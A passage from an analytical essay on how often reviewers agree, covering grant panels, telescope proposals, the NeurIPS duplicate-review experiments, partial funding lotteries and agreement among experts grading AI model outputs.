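Agreement was still very low. Forscher and colleagues put the reliability of three reviewers at 0.2 and calculate that it would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one reviewer's reliability is then about 0.08, which means two reviewers would put 52% of pairs in the same order. This result counts against the view that range restriction alone produced the zero agreement Pier found, because a gap of two points on a nine-point scale is not a narrow range.

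But it doesn't show that real NIH reviewers are this unreliable. All 48 proposals came from scientists who eventually won the grant, and the sample left out the worst submissions NIH receives. The conditions were also artificial. The reviewers were paid $300, the experimenters had replaced the names on the proposals with invented ones, and the conference call the reviewers had been promised never took place.

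The invented names may have lowered agreement, because real reviewers often know the applicants, and some of their agreement may come from a shared knowledge of who is well regarded. Even in the experiment, the only criterion on which reviewers were fairly consistent was the quality of the investigator, where three reviewers reached a reliability of about 0.3. For the significance of the research, reaching 0.5 would take at least 17 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers can judge an investigator by counting past grants and publications. Different reviewers will get the same count, whether or not it predicts good science.

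### European funders

The Austrian Science Fund kept the scores of funded and rejected applications alike, which avoids the problem of selection. A study of 23,414 of its ratings found an ICC of 0.26 for one reviewer and about 0.50 for the mean of the two or three reviewers that an application typically had. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a report on a trial of reviewer feedback, gives average-score ICCs of 0.38 to 0.55 for the fund's six research areas. (The same report describes the single-reviewer values from the US National Science Foundation as averages too, which makes the American reviewers look much worse than the Austrian ones.)

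The largest data set comes from Norway, where Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and could analyse 89,284 of them. The ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65 in their summary are for the mean of all the reviews an application received, which numbered between 3.5 and 4.7 on average. A single review had an ICC of 0.18 to 0.29, close to the Austrian figure. To reach the common standard of 0.75, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam fourteen.

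Hesselberg and colleagues then asked which features of reviewers and applications were associated with more disagreement. They measured disagreement as the distance between each score and the average score for the same application. On average, this distance was 0.57 points on the seven-point scale. The table shows how much it changed with each feature when the others were held constant.

| Feature | Change in points | Change relative to the mean |
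|---|---|---|
| All reviewers of one gender, instead of an even split | −0.01 | −2% |
| Reviewers' ages more varied by one standard deviation | +0.007 | +1% |
| In-depth review | −0.032 | −6% |
| Review by an outside specialist | +0.088 | +15% |
| Application in the humanities, instead of mathematics or natural sciences | +0.072 | +13% |
| Ten years later | −0.07 | −12% |

The share of young reviewers and the size of the grant made no clear difference to agreement. With so many reviews, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant, and a funder that matched its reviewers by age and gender would probably see little change in agreement.

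Austria showed the opposite pattern across disciplines, with reliability highest in the humanities and lowest in the biosciences. Both findings can be true, because the Norwegian measure is a distance in points, while the ICC used in Austria also depends on how much the applications differ. The Norwegian result is also due almost entirely to how one funder, the Research Council of Norway, runs its humanities panels.

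The difference between the two measures may also explain an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports very high agreement among reviewers for a large European Union research programme. It too measures agreement by distance from the average score, and it suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason for the high agreement. When nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores can't be far apart, even if the reviewers agree little about which proposals are best.

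### Telescope time

Astronomers compete for observing time much as other scientists compete for grants. At ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, they request more than seven times the hours available. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analyses over 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from 13 rounds of applications. Until 2019, panels of six to eight astronomers scored about a hundred proposals each and then met to discuss the better ones. Since 2021, nearly every team that submits a proposal has had to supply a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from best to worst without a meeting. If the reviewer does not complete the reviews, the observatory rejects the team's proposal.

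Two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order only 56 to 57% of the time. Individual scores were also widely scattered under the earlier panels, and discussion only partly reduced the scatter, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come only from the new system, which lets graduate students review and has no discussion. Reviewers under the new system can read one another's comments before they finalise their rankings, but they changed only 6.5% of their ranks after doing so. Prior selection can't explain the low agreement by narrowing the range of quality, because the data include every ordinary proposal, good or bad.

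Converting correlations to pairs puts all these results on one scale. For ALMA, the conversion is from pairs to a correlation, which is about 0.2. The numbers in brackets are how many reviewers each mean includes.

| Reviews | One reviewer | Mean of several | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, 48 studies | 0.34 | | 61% |
| NIH, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) | 61% |
| NIH, 25 funded applications | 0 | 0 (3) | 50% |
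| NIH, 48 R01 proposals | 0.08 | 0.20 (3) | 52% |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) | 58% |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7) | 59% |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6) | 56% |
| ALMA | about 0.2 | about 0.7 (10) | 56–57% |

Most of the percentages are slightly too low for two reviewers who both read both applications in a pair, because the ICCs used to calculate them count differences in how severely reviewers score as error. Even so, the percentages vary strikingly little between fields and countries when the range of applications is wide. ALMA's individual reviewers are no better than the others, but its final ranking is probably more reliable than NIH's initial scores because ten people contribute to it.

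### Agreement on weak and strong work

Reviewers seem to agree least about which of the good applications are the best, which is what a funder with little money needs to know. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) studied 725 biomedical applications, each scored by two reviewers from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The pairs agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top ones.

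Much of this contrast could arise by chance. A score of 2.0 or better counted as fundable, while the mean score was 2.77 with a standard deviation of 0.98. If scores are roughly normal, only about 22% of them fall in the fundable range. A second reviewer who picked scores at random in these proportions would agree with 78% of the first reviewer's rejections and 22% of the first reviewer's favourites. The real reviewers improved on chance about equally at both ends, closing some 15% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Two reviewers may both reject an application that one considers mediocre and the other dreadful, and the real reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications than on the good ones.

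Better evidence comes from the 2,076 NIH applications. Among the best-scoring ones, the ICC was zero until the selection included more than two thirds of all applications. Among the worst-scoring ones, it began to rise when the selection included around 45%. Selecting on the reviewers' own scores lowers the ICC at both ends, so the difference between them is probably real. Reviewers could tell a poor application from a very poor one more easily than a good one from an excellent one. Perhaps that's because an application can fail in obvious ways, such as having no control group, while excellent ones differ mainly in how much their results would matter.

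Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, quote two critics, Fang and Casadevall, who think that reviewers can usually identify the top 20 to 30% of applications but can't pick out the top 10%. If they are right, the same reviewers will choose tolerably well when a funder can support a third of its applicants but badly when it can support only a tenth.

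### Severity

Some reviewers are harsher than others, but this explains only part of their disagreement. In *Peer review* (2022), an experiment on how reviewers respond to risk, scientists scored proposals based on mock comments, and those who were generally lenient gave better scores. Forscher and colleagues also found some lasting differences between reviewers, but these were much smaller than the variation that remained after accounting for both the reviewer and the proposal.

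When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the Norwegian scores for each reviewer's severity, disagreement fell by just 0.009 points, or about 1.5%. This may slightly understate the role of severity, because a typical reviewer scored about 20 applications, and one who happened to get 20 weak ones would look harsh. ALMA's rankings also suggest that severity explains little of the disagreement. Each reviewer had to rank ten proposals from first to last, so none could be harsh or lenient, yet they agreed on only a few more pairs than they would have by chance.

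Severity mattered far more among Starch's ten English instructors than among grant reviewers, largely because of one instructor. Grant reviewers differ less in severity perhaps because they work with written definitions for each score, and funders may stop inviting the most eccentric ones. Most of their disagreement comes from *e*, their reactions to particular applications.

### Expertise

Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but they agreed less. Outside specialists' scores were 15% further apart than those of panel members who also did in-depth reviews, as the table shows. They were about 10% further apart than those of ordinary panel members, who read less closely and agreed slightly less than the in-depth panel reviewers. The funders didn't assign specialists at random and may have sent them the most complicated applications, which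 could explain some of the difference.

Specialists also tend to be stricter. In Gallo and colleagues' study, reviewers gave an application a worse score the more expert they considered themselves on its topic. In an earlier experiment that hid the applicants' names, researchers found the same pattern and suggested that experts notice more weaknesses. A study of real NIH panels, however, found that applicants did better if the panel included people who had cited their work. Those reviewers knew the applicants' names and earlier research, so they may have had good reason for confidence, or may have favoured people they knew.

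If experts are stricter about their own subject, the same reviewer will be harsher on applications in their specialty than on others. This variation is pattern noise, and it would not show up as severity in the reviewer's average. A funder that sends an application to one close specialist and one generalist would therefore create some disagreement through its choice of reviewers.

### Criteria

Reviewers can see the same facts in an application and weigh them differently. In *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) studied how reviewers rate applications. Guthrie and colleagues conclude from this work that reviewers differ in how long they spend, how they assess an application and how much weight they give each criterion. Pier's reviewers also each had their own way of turning weaknesses into scores.

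The effect grows when reviewers come from different professions. Guthrie and colleagues cite a study whose reviewers had backgrounds in research, practice or policy, where the ICC was only 0.12. Those reviewers agreed more with others from their own discipline. If a researcher praises an elegant study and a hospital manager marks it down because no hospital could use it, the funder probably hasn't decided whether it wants to pay for elegant research or usable research.

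In the experiment on risk, reviewers' own tolerance for risk did not predict how they scored proposals, although a proposal's risks affected its score more than its strengths did. The reviewers seem to have shared a dislike of risky proposals, which would lower the scores of bold research without reducing agreement.

### Ambiguous applications

Some applications may divide any group of reviewers, because the plan is vague or the idea is a gamble. Hesselberg and colleagues think this is a main cause of disagreement. They attribute 24.1% of the variance to applications, 3.1% to reviewers and 55.2% to a residual that neither explains. (Most of the rest was between funders, and nearly all of that came from the small Kavli Trust.)

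These percentages divide up the variance of the disagreement index, not the variance of the scores. The 24.1% reflects how much more scattered the scores were for some applications than for others. An ICC would instead measure the share of the variance in scores that reflects the applications' quality. The 3.1% means that few reviewers were consistently further from their colleagues than the rest.

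Even on this reading, the 24.1% is weak evidence of ambiguity, because part of it follows from how the index is calculated. If two reviewers give an application a 4 and a 6, both are one point from the average. Two reviewers' distances from their average always match, so the application accounts for all the variation in the index, however clear it is. The distances are still linked when there are more reviewers. If every application were equally clear and every reviewer's error were a random draw from the same normal distribution, the application would still account for about 22% of the variance in the index with three reviewers and about 10% with four. The Norwegian applications had between two and nine reviewers each, and those at the Research Council, which supplied most of the data, averaged about three and a half.

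The residual has a similar problem. Random errors vary in size, so the distances would vary a good deal even if the applications and reviewers were all alike. A large residual could therefore come from stable differences in taste, from reviewers having good and bad days, or from carelessness. None of these studies had the same reviewers score the same applications twice, so their data can't separate these causes.

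Ambiguity would be easier to test. If some applications really do divide reviewers, an application that splits one group should also split a second group that hasn't seen the first group's scores. The test needs many reviews of each application, which funders almost never collect. But the R01 experiment has about 26 reviews for each of its 48 proposals, and its scores are public, so anyone could run the test by randomly splitting the reviewers in half.

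## What happens when the reviewers are redrawn

The reliability coefficient of a set of scores doesn't show how often the decisions applicants care about would change with different reviewers. To find out, researchers have sent the same proposals or papers to a second group of equally qualified reviewers and compared the outcomes.

### National Science Foundation proposals

In 1981 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published an early experiment of this kind in *Science*. Harnad (1985) describes the design in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*. The team took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. New reviewers then rated them by post, as the NSF's own reviewers had done. In both rounds, each proposal had between three and four reviewers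 on average.

The team ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each group's average ratings. A quarter of the proposals were "reversals", which came in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Random rankings would have reversed half of them, so the team concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on its merits and its applicant, and about half on which reviewers it happens to get.

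Harnad objects that the count of reversals only restates, more dramatically, what the correlations already show. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields. The formula for agreement on pairs also gives the chance that two scores fall on the same side of their medians. With these correlations, it predicts a reversal rate of 27 to 30%, slightly higher than the team found.

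The variances that Harnad quotes for solid-state physics also fit. Individual reviewers' ratings of the same proposal had a variance of about 50, which falls to about 12 for the mean of four ratings. Harnad's text gives the variance between proposals as 243, but this must be 24.3 with a missing decimal point, because 243 would imply a correlation of 0.95. One reviewer's reliability is then about 0.33.

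A more serious objection is that nobody made new funding decisions from the second set of reviews. NSF programme officers also read the reviewers' comments, and average ratings explained 92% of the variation in their decisions in chemical dynamics and 70% in solid-state physics by one method, but 54% and 47% by another. The new reviewers knew that their ratings would have no effect, and they rated the proposals about 7% lower. Half the sampled proposals had won funding, whereas a year earlier the NSF had funded 36 to 41% of new proposals in these fields. The experiment measured how much the rankings changed, but it gives only an indication of how many grants would have gone to other people.

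In *Refereeing and Peer Review*, Garfield (1993) quotes Jonathan Cole's view that reviewers differ for good reasons, such as how much priority they give to a subject. The team found no sign that the NSF had picked biased reviewers, and physicists agreed with one another no more than social scientists did.

### Decisions near the cut-off

Quality varies by degrees, but a journal has to either accept or reject each paper. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Peer Review a Coin Toss* (2011) illustrates this with the journal *Molecular Ecology*, which accepted 332 papers and rejected 369 in 2006. A paper's chance of acceptance rose along an S-shaped curve as its average score improved, so papers with middling scores could be either accepted or rejected.

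Suppose a share *p* of all possible committees would accept a given paper. Two committees picked at random will disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a paper at the cut-off, *p* is 0.5 and they disagree half the time. If *p* is 0.9, they disagree 18% of the time, and if it is 0.99, about 2%. The number of reversed decisions therefore depends on how noisy the scores are and how many papers are close to the cut-off.

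Some reviewers also have more influence than others over applications near the cutoff. A commentator on Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993) pointed out that when money is tight, one unenthusiastic review can get an application rejected. A panel member who uses the whole scale, as Starch's Grader A did, can then decide more outcomes than colleagues who give nearly everything a similar score.

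### The two NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees make real decisions on the same papers. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly divided the programme committee in two and had both halves review 166 papers, about a tenth of those submitted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as organisers of the 2021 conference, which was more than five times as large, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

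For the 2021 experiment, the organizers picked a tenth of the papers at random and assigned each one twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, the senior members who lead the discussion of a paper and recommend a decision. They then split the reviewers and chairs at random between two copies of the paper. Authors knew about the experiment and answered each set of reviews separately, but the committees did not know about it. A paper was accepted if either committee wanted it and the other had found no fatal flaw, so the conference accepted 92 papers that it would have rejected without the experiment.

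| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

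The last two rows describe the same disagreements. In 2021 the two committees together issued 401 acceptances and 1,363 rejections. The 203 papers they disagreed on each received one acceptance and one rejection, so these papers account for 51% of the acceptances but only 15% of the rejections. An acceptance was therefore much more likely than a rejection to depend on the luck of which committee reviewed the paper, though far more authors were rejected than accepted.

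In a Communications of the ACM article about the 2014 experiment, John Langford defined the *arbitrariness* of a conference as the chance that a second committee would reject an accepted paper. He put it at about 60%, which follows from 26% disagreement and the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22%. But the committees accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers, and using that rate gives 49%.

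Beygelzimer and colleagues' 2021 total counts as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Both committees would probably have rejected most of them. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and kappa is 0.31. The experiment also led some authors to behave differently. In 50 cases they replied only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy, which may have made the two committees' decisions less alike. Committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others.

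Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of disputed papers to read the other committee's reviews, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair thought the paper was borderline. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. If the organisers did not count a disagreement when a chair had marked the decision as open to change, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%.

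In 24 cases each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so not every disputed paper was a close call. Sometimes one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A more careful review could have prevented these errors, but two committees could both do their jobs perfectly and still disagree about how interesting a paper is.

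Co-authors also disagree about their own papers. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers agreed on about 67% of pairs. That would correspond to a correlation of 0.5, which is higher than most reviewers achieve but still far from consensus.

### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

Committees at NeurIPS also choose a few accepted papers for talks ("orals") or short highlights ("spotlights"). In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Each set rejected more than half of the papers the other had chosen as spotlights.

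Chance makes any very selective list unstable. The correlation between the two committees' final average scores was 0.586. If one committee scores a paper two standard deviations above the mean, the other will on average score it only 0.586 × 2 = 1.17 standard deviations above, because a very high score is usually partly due to luck. That is above the cutoff of 0.75 for the top 22.7% of papers, but well below the cutoff of 1.87 for the top 3.1%.

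The table compares this effect with the results. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the chairs' notes on which decisions could change to calculate how the decisions would have differed if the conference had been more or less selective. The "noisy scores" column is calculated assuming normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.586 and two committees that each accept the same share of papers, choosing those with the highest scores.

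| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | Expected from noisy scores | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 74% | 97% |
| Without the most doubtful acceptances | 16.0% | 63% | 55% | 84% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 49% | 77% |
| With the most promising rejections | 34.4% | 43% | 40% | 66% |

Noisy scores explain almost all the arbitrariness in the actual decisions. If the committees had ignored their discussions and accepted papers by average score, they would have disagreed nearly as often. By the calculation, they should have shared about seven orals and spotlights, but they shared only three, although with so few papers some of that gap could be chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that chairs choose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than quality.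 The results also fit evidence from grant review that experts find it harder to tell good from excellent than poor from very poor.

A stricter conference would still have fewer disagreements in total. With a 3.1% acceptance rate, the two committees disagree on only 5.8% of all papers, because both reject nearly everything. Acceptance would then depend mostly on luck, but an organiser who looked only at the overall disagreement rate would think the process had improved.

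In another commentary on Cicchetti's article, Stephen Cole argued that physicists don't agree about new research any more than sociologists do, but physics journals accept most submissions and leave readers to ignore the bad ones. Sociology journals reject most submissions on the advice of two or three referees, so they turn away many papers that other sociologists would have found useful. A funder can't accept most applications, because its money is limited.

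### From committees to single reviewers

The experiments also provide an estimate of how reliable one reviewer is. The correlation between two committees' average scores is the reliability of an average, and the Spearman-Brown formula can be turned round to give the reliability of a single score:

*r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)*

NeurIPS papers usually had three or four reviewers per committee.

| Scores | Correlation between committees | One reviewer, if *k* = 3 | One reviewer, if *k* = 4 |
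|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 2021, before discussion | 0.575 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 2021, after discussion | 0.586 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

These values are similar to those from journals and European funders, and a little higher than the 0.19 to 0.23 that Guthrie and colleagues list from other analyses of grant review.

These figures are much lower than the 50% that Cortes and Lawrence got by fitting their score model to the 2014 reviews. They estimated a variance of 1.28 for quality (*f*), 0.24 for reviewers' severity (*b*) and 1.27 for reviewers' particular reactions (*e*). After a correction for severity, quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 50% of the variance. This is the source of the often-quoted finding that reviews are half subjective. Lawrence's slides in *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2021) present the correlation of roughly 50% between committees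 as support for this figure.

But the model's 50% applies to one reviewer's score, while the correlation is between averages of several. If single scores had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three should correlate at 0.75 and averages of four at 0.80. The observed correlation of 0.55 is much lower, which contradicts the model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 166 papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.65.

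One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee share something that the other committee lacks. Nearly every paper had only one committee, so the model could not separate what that committee's members shared from what all reviewers would share, and counted both as quality. To match the correlation of 0.55, between a quarter and a third of the 1.28 would have to be specific to the committee. The correlation between two reviewers from different committees would then be about 0.35. This is higher than the 2014 values in the table because the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers on a committee make independent errors.

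Discussion could produce this kind of agreement, because reviewers read one another's comments and may move their scores closer together. If they all move towards their average, the average stays the same, so the committee's members agree more with one another, but the committee agrees no better with any other committee. The 2021 scores fit this account, since the correlation between committees barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Pier's simulated NIH panels showed the same pattern in a more extreme form.

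The evidence is incomplete because it is unclear which scores Cortes and Lawrence used. They published the method in *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) two days before authors could reply to reviews, when reviewers had not yet discussed the papers. If their variances come from those early scores, discussion can't explain the gap. Reviewers might instead have agreed because whoever assigned them to a paper chose people with similar views. Settling this would require comparing agreement within each committee before and after discussion.

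### Simulated committees at ICLR

Running a conference twice is expensive, so it would be useful to estimate reversals from ordinary reviews. Feilian Huang, an independent researcher, attempted this in *The Review Lottery* (2026) for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews. Huang analysed 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025.

Huang first estimated that differences between papers accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. A second model, fitted to ICLR's actual decisions, converted a committee's scores into an acceptance or a rejection. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper, each with as many reviewers as ICLR used that year. The two committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers that had received a decision. Submissions grew about 24-fold over the period, but Huang found no robust trend in disagreement.

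To check the method, Huang compared its results for 2021 with that year's NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. The real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of papers. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed on 24.0%, which is within the margin of error. With four, which Huang found was the usual number at NeurIPS, they disagreed on 21.9%, significantly less than the real committees.

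Huang suggests that discussion may be why the simulated committees are too consistent. ICLR reviewers settled on their public scores after reading each other's reviews, and Huang cites a study in which disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by about 9 to 10% after authors replied. In the model, agreement that comes from discussion counts as a sign of the paper's quality.

Area chairs could also be the cause, since the simulation assumes they always follow the scores. When Huang allowed their decisions to vary at random, disagreement in the four-reviewer simulation rose to 25.7%, close to the real value. But random decisions can't explain why the correlation between committees' average scores was 0.67 in the simulation and only 0.59 for the real committees. Convergence during discussion or differences between the two conferences could explain it.

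The check would also miss a large overestimate of the reviewers' reliability. When Huang assumed that only 20% of the variation came from the papers, about half the fitted value, the simulated disagreement was 25.6% and still passed. At 70%, it was 11.5% and clearly failed. The check can therefore rule out very reliable reviewers but not very unreliable ones, and the estimate of 20 to 25% is more likely to be too low than too high.

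### Scores and later citations

Committees that agreed perfectly could still choose the wrong papers. As outside evidence of quality, Cortes and Lawrence checked how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. The correlation between review scores and citations was only 0.05 among accepted papers, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they traced to other venues. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

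Scores vary less among accepted papers than among rejected ones, and this range restriction explains part of the difference between the two correlations. If scores are normally distributed, the conference accepts the top quarter by score, and scores predict citations equally well at every level, then a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation is 0.05, which supports Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion, but less strongly than the raw comparison with 0.22 suggests.

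Citations are an imperfect measure of quality too. Papers attract more of them if they are on popular topics or supply a widely used tool or data set, while a correct but specialised proof may attract few. Papers at a prestigious conference also gain readers whatever their merits. This makes it hard to judge rejected papers by how they fared elsewhere, though it would not affect a comparison among accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that more than a third of the rejected papers later appeared in other high-quality venues, and they advise authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection.

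### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably separate the applications near the cut-off, a funder could draw lots among them. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers first remove the weak applications and may also pick a few outstanding ones to fund outright. A random draw then decides among the rest.

*Research Funding* argues for such a scheme, especially on the grounds that individual reviewers have too much power when money is tight and that those who serve four-year terms can shape a whole field. It cites an analysis of 18,959 NIH R01 grant applications, which estimated that reviewer bias affected about a quarter of funding decisions. A draw gives every application in the middle group the same chance, however much one reviewer dislikes it. The article also describes the 1981 NSF experiment as evidence that funding was largely a matter of chance, which goes further than the experimenters'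 own estimate of about half.

A lottery does not make outcomes more consistent, because a second draw would produce different winners. Suppose a funder can fund 20 of 100 applications, and the average scores have a reliability of 0.5, as they did at the Austrian Science Fund. If it funds the 20 with the highest scores, a new set of reviewers would replace about 56% of the winners. If it instead funds the top ten and draws the other ten from those ranked 11th to 30th, new reviewers and a new draw would replace about 60%.

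Researchers seem to have a realistic idea of the first figure. *Can't We Do Better* reports a survey that asked them to imagine two panels of ten experts, each choosing 20 of the same 100 proposals. More than half expected the second panel to replace at least half of the first panel's choices. In an earlier survey, the most common answer was a quarter.

A draw throws away some information, because even unreliable scores are better than none and the application ranked 11th is probably a little better than the one ranked 30th. In the example, however, the draw reduces the winners' average advantage in quality over a typical applicant by only about 7%. If the funder put all 100 applications into the draw, the winners would be no better than average.

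A partial lottery also needs cut-offs, because reviewers must decide which applications enter the draw and which skip it. Those decisions are just as noisy as the one they replace, but less depends on them. In the example, an application that slips from 30th place to 31st loses a 50% chance of a grant, whereas under strict ranking one that slips from 20th to 21st loses the grant.

The draw changes the expected results so little that the case for it depends mainly on its other effects. Panels could stop arguing over tiny differences in score, and applicants would know that chance had played a part. The Health Research Council of New Zealand had another reason for introducing a lottery for a new type of grant. It wanted to support transformative research and encourage fresh ideas, and did not think the traditional process suited that aim.

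It is hard to establish whether a lottery funds better research. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes the difficulty of comparing funding schemes without other differences distorting the result. A draw lets a funder measure what a grant achieved by comparing the later work of winners and losers in the middle group, who differ only by chance. It does not show whether a panel would have chosen better projects from the same group. To test that, a funder would have to split the middle group at random, let a panel choose from one half and a draw from the other, and follow both sets of winners for years.

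## How far people agree when they grade AI outputs

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, used contractors' judgements as training data. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant used the same kind of data in 2022. In 2023, the benchmark MT-Bench compared an automated grader's choices between chatbot answers with people's choices. Agreement rates from such projects are hard to compare because they depend on whose judgements the researchers compared and how they counted ties.

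Suppose two graders each judge 100 pairs of answers and may call a tie. They give the same verdict on 60 pairs, including two they both call ties. On 22 pairs, one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and on the remaining 18 they pick opposite winners. Their exact agreement is 60%. If a tie against a win counts as half an agreement, the figure is 71%. If the researcher drops every pair that either grader called a tie, 76 pairs remain and the graders agree on 58 of them, or 76%.

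### Professional work in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or designing a factory layout. Experts from the relevant occupation read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work done in response. The main results compare a model's work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to explain disagreement between the experts.

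Two experts who compared the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Both figures count half an agreement when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, so the experts may have given identical verdicts less than 70.8% of the time.

Chance agreement also depends on how often a model wins, ties and loses, so it isn't necessarily 50% here. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. If a tenth of all verdicts on it were ties, two experts who gave verdicts at random in these proportions would score 52%. For a weak model that loses 85% of its comparisons, ties 5% and wins 10%, they would score 78%. The experts' 70.8% agreement is an average over models of varying strength. If chance agreement averaged 52%, the experts got about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, but if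 it averaged 65%, they got only 17% of the way. Patwardhan and colleagues say they don't report kappa because their verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa was designed for ordered verdicts and would have shown how far the agreement exceeded chance.

The experts considered structure, style, formatting and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert who cares most about slide layout and one who checks the arithmetic could disagree without either making a mistake. The blinding was also imperfect. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who recognised a model and shared an opinion of it would have agreed more often than if they had judged only the work.

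### From 0.95 to 0.30

Other graders have agreed far more or far less than this. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors marked 1,200 answers to an exam on Linux commands. Students wrote the answers, but checking them is much like checking short technical answers from an AI model. The ICC for a single instructor's marks was 0.949. On questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, the instructors' marks differed by 0.028 points on average. Yet one instructor would have failed 39% of the students and another 45%, because the average final grade, 5.4 out of 10, was close to the pass mark of 5.

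Agreement was higher still on *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that involve reading drawings, scans and charts. Its graders use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the finished work either meets or fails. Three experts independently applied these rubrics to frontier models' work on 50 tasks. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996.

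At the other end of the scale, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkillAudit*, had experts review 75 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that prepare an AI agent for jobs such as searching the medical literature or planning a study. Two experts gave each skill a score out of 100 and one of four verdicts, from ready for release to reject. The ICC was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.49. The experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average, and in one case by more than 50. They chose the same verdict for only 28 of the 75 skills. ("Expert 1" was in fact two people, who reviewed 45 and 30 skills, so the ICC doesn't describe a single pair of graders.)

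Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from human-written and AI-written reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the 82 papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms, 908 in all. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they considered it correct, and its evidence only if they also considered it at least marginally significant. The chance column below is calculated from the agreement rate and kappa.

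| Question | Criticisms | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it give enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

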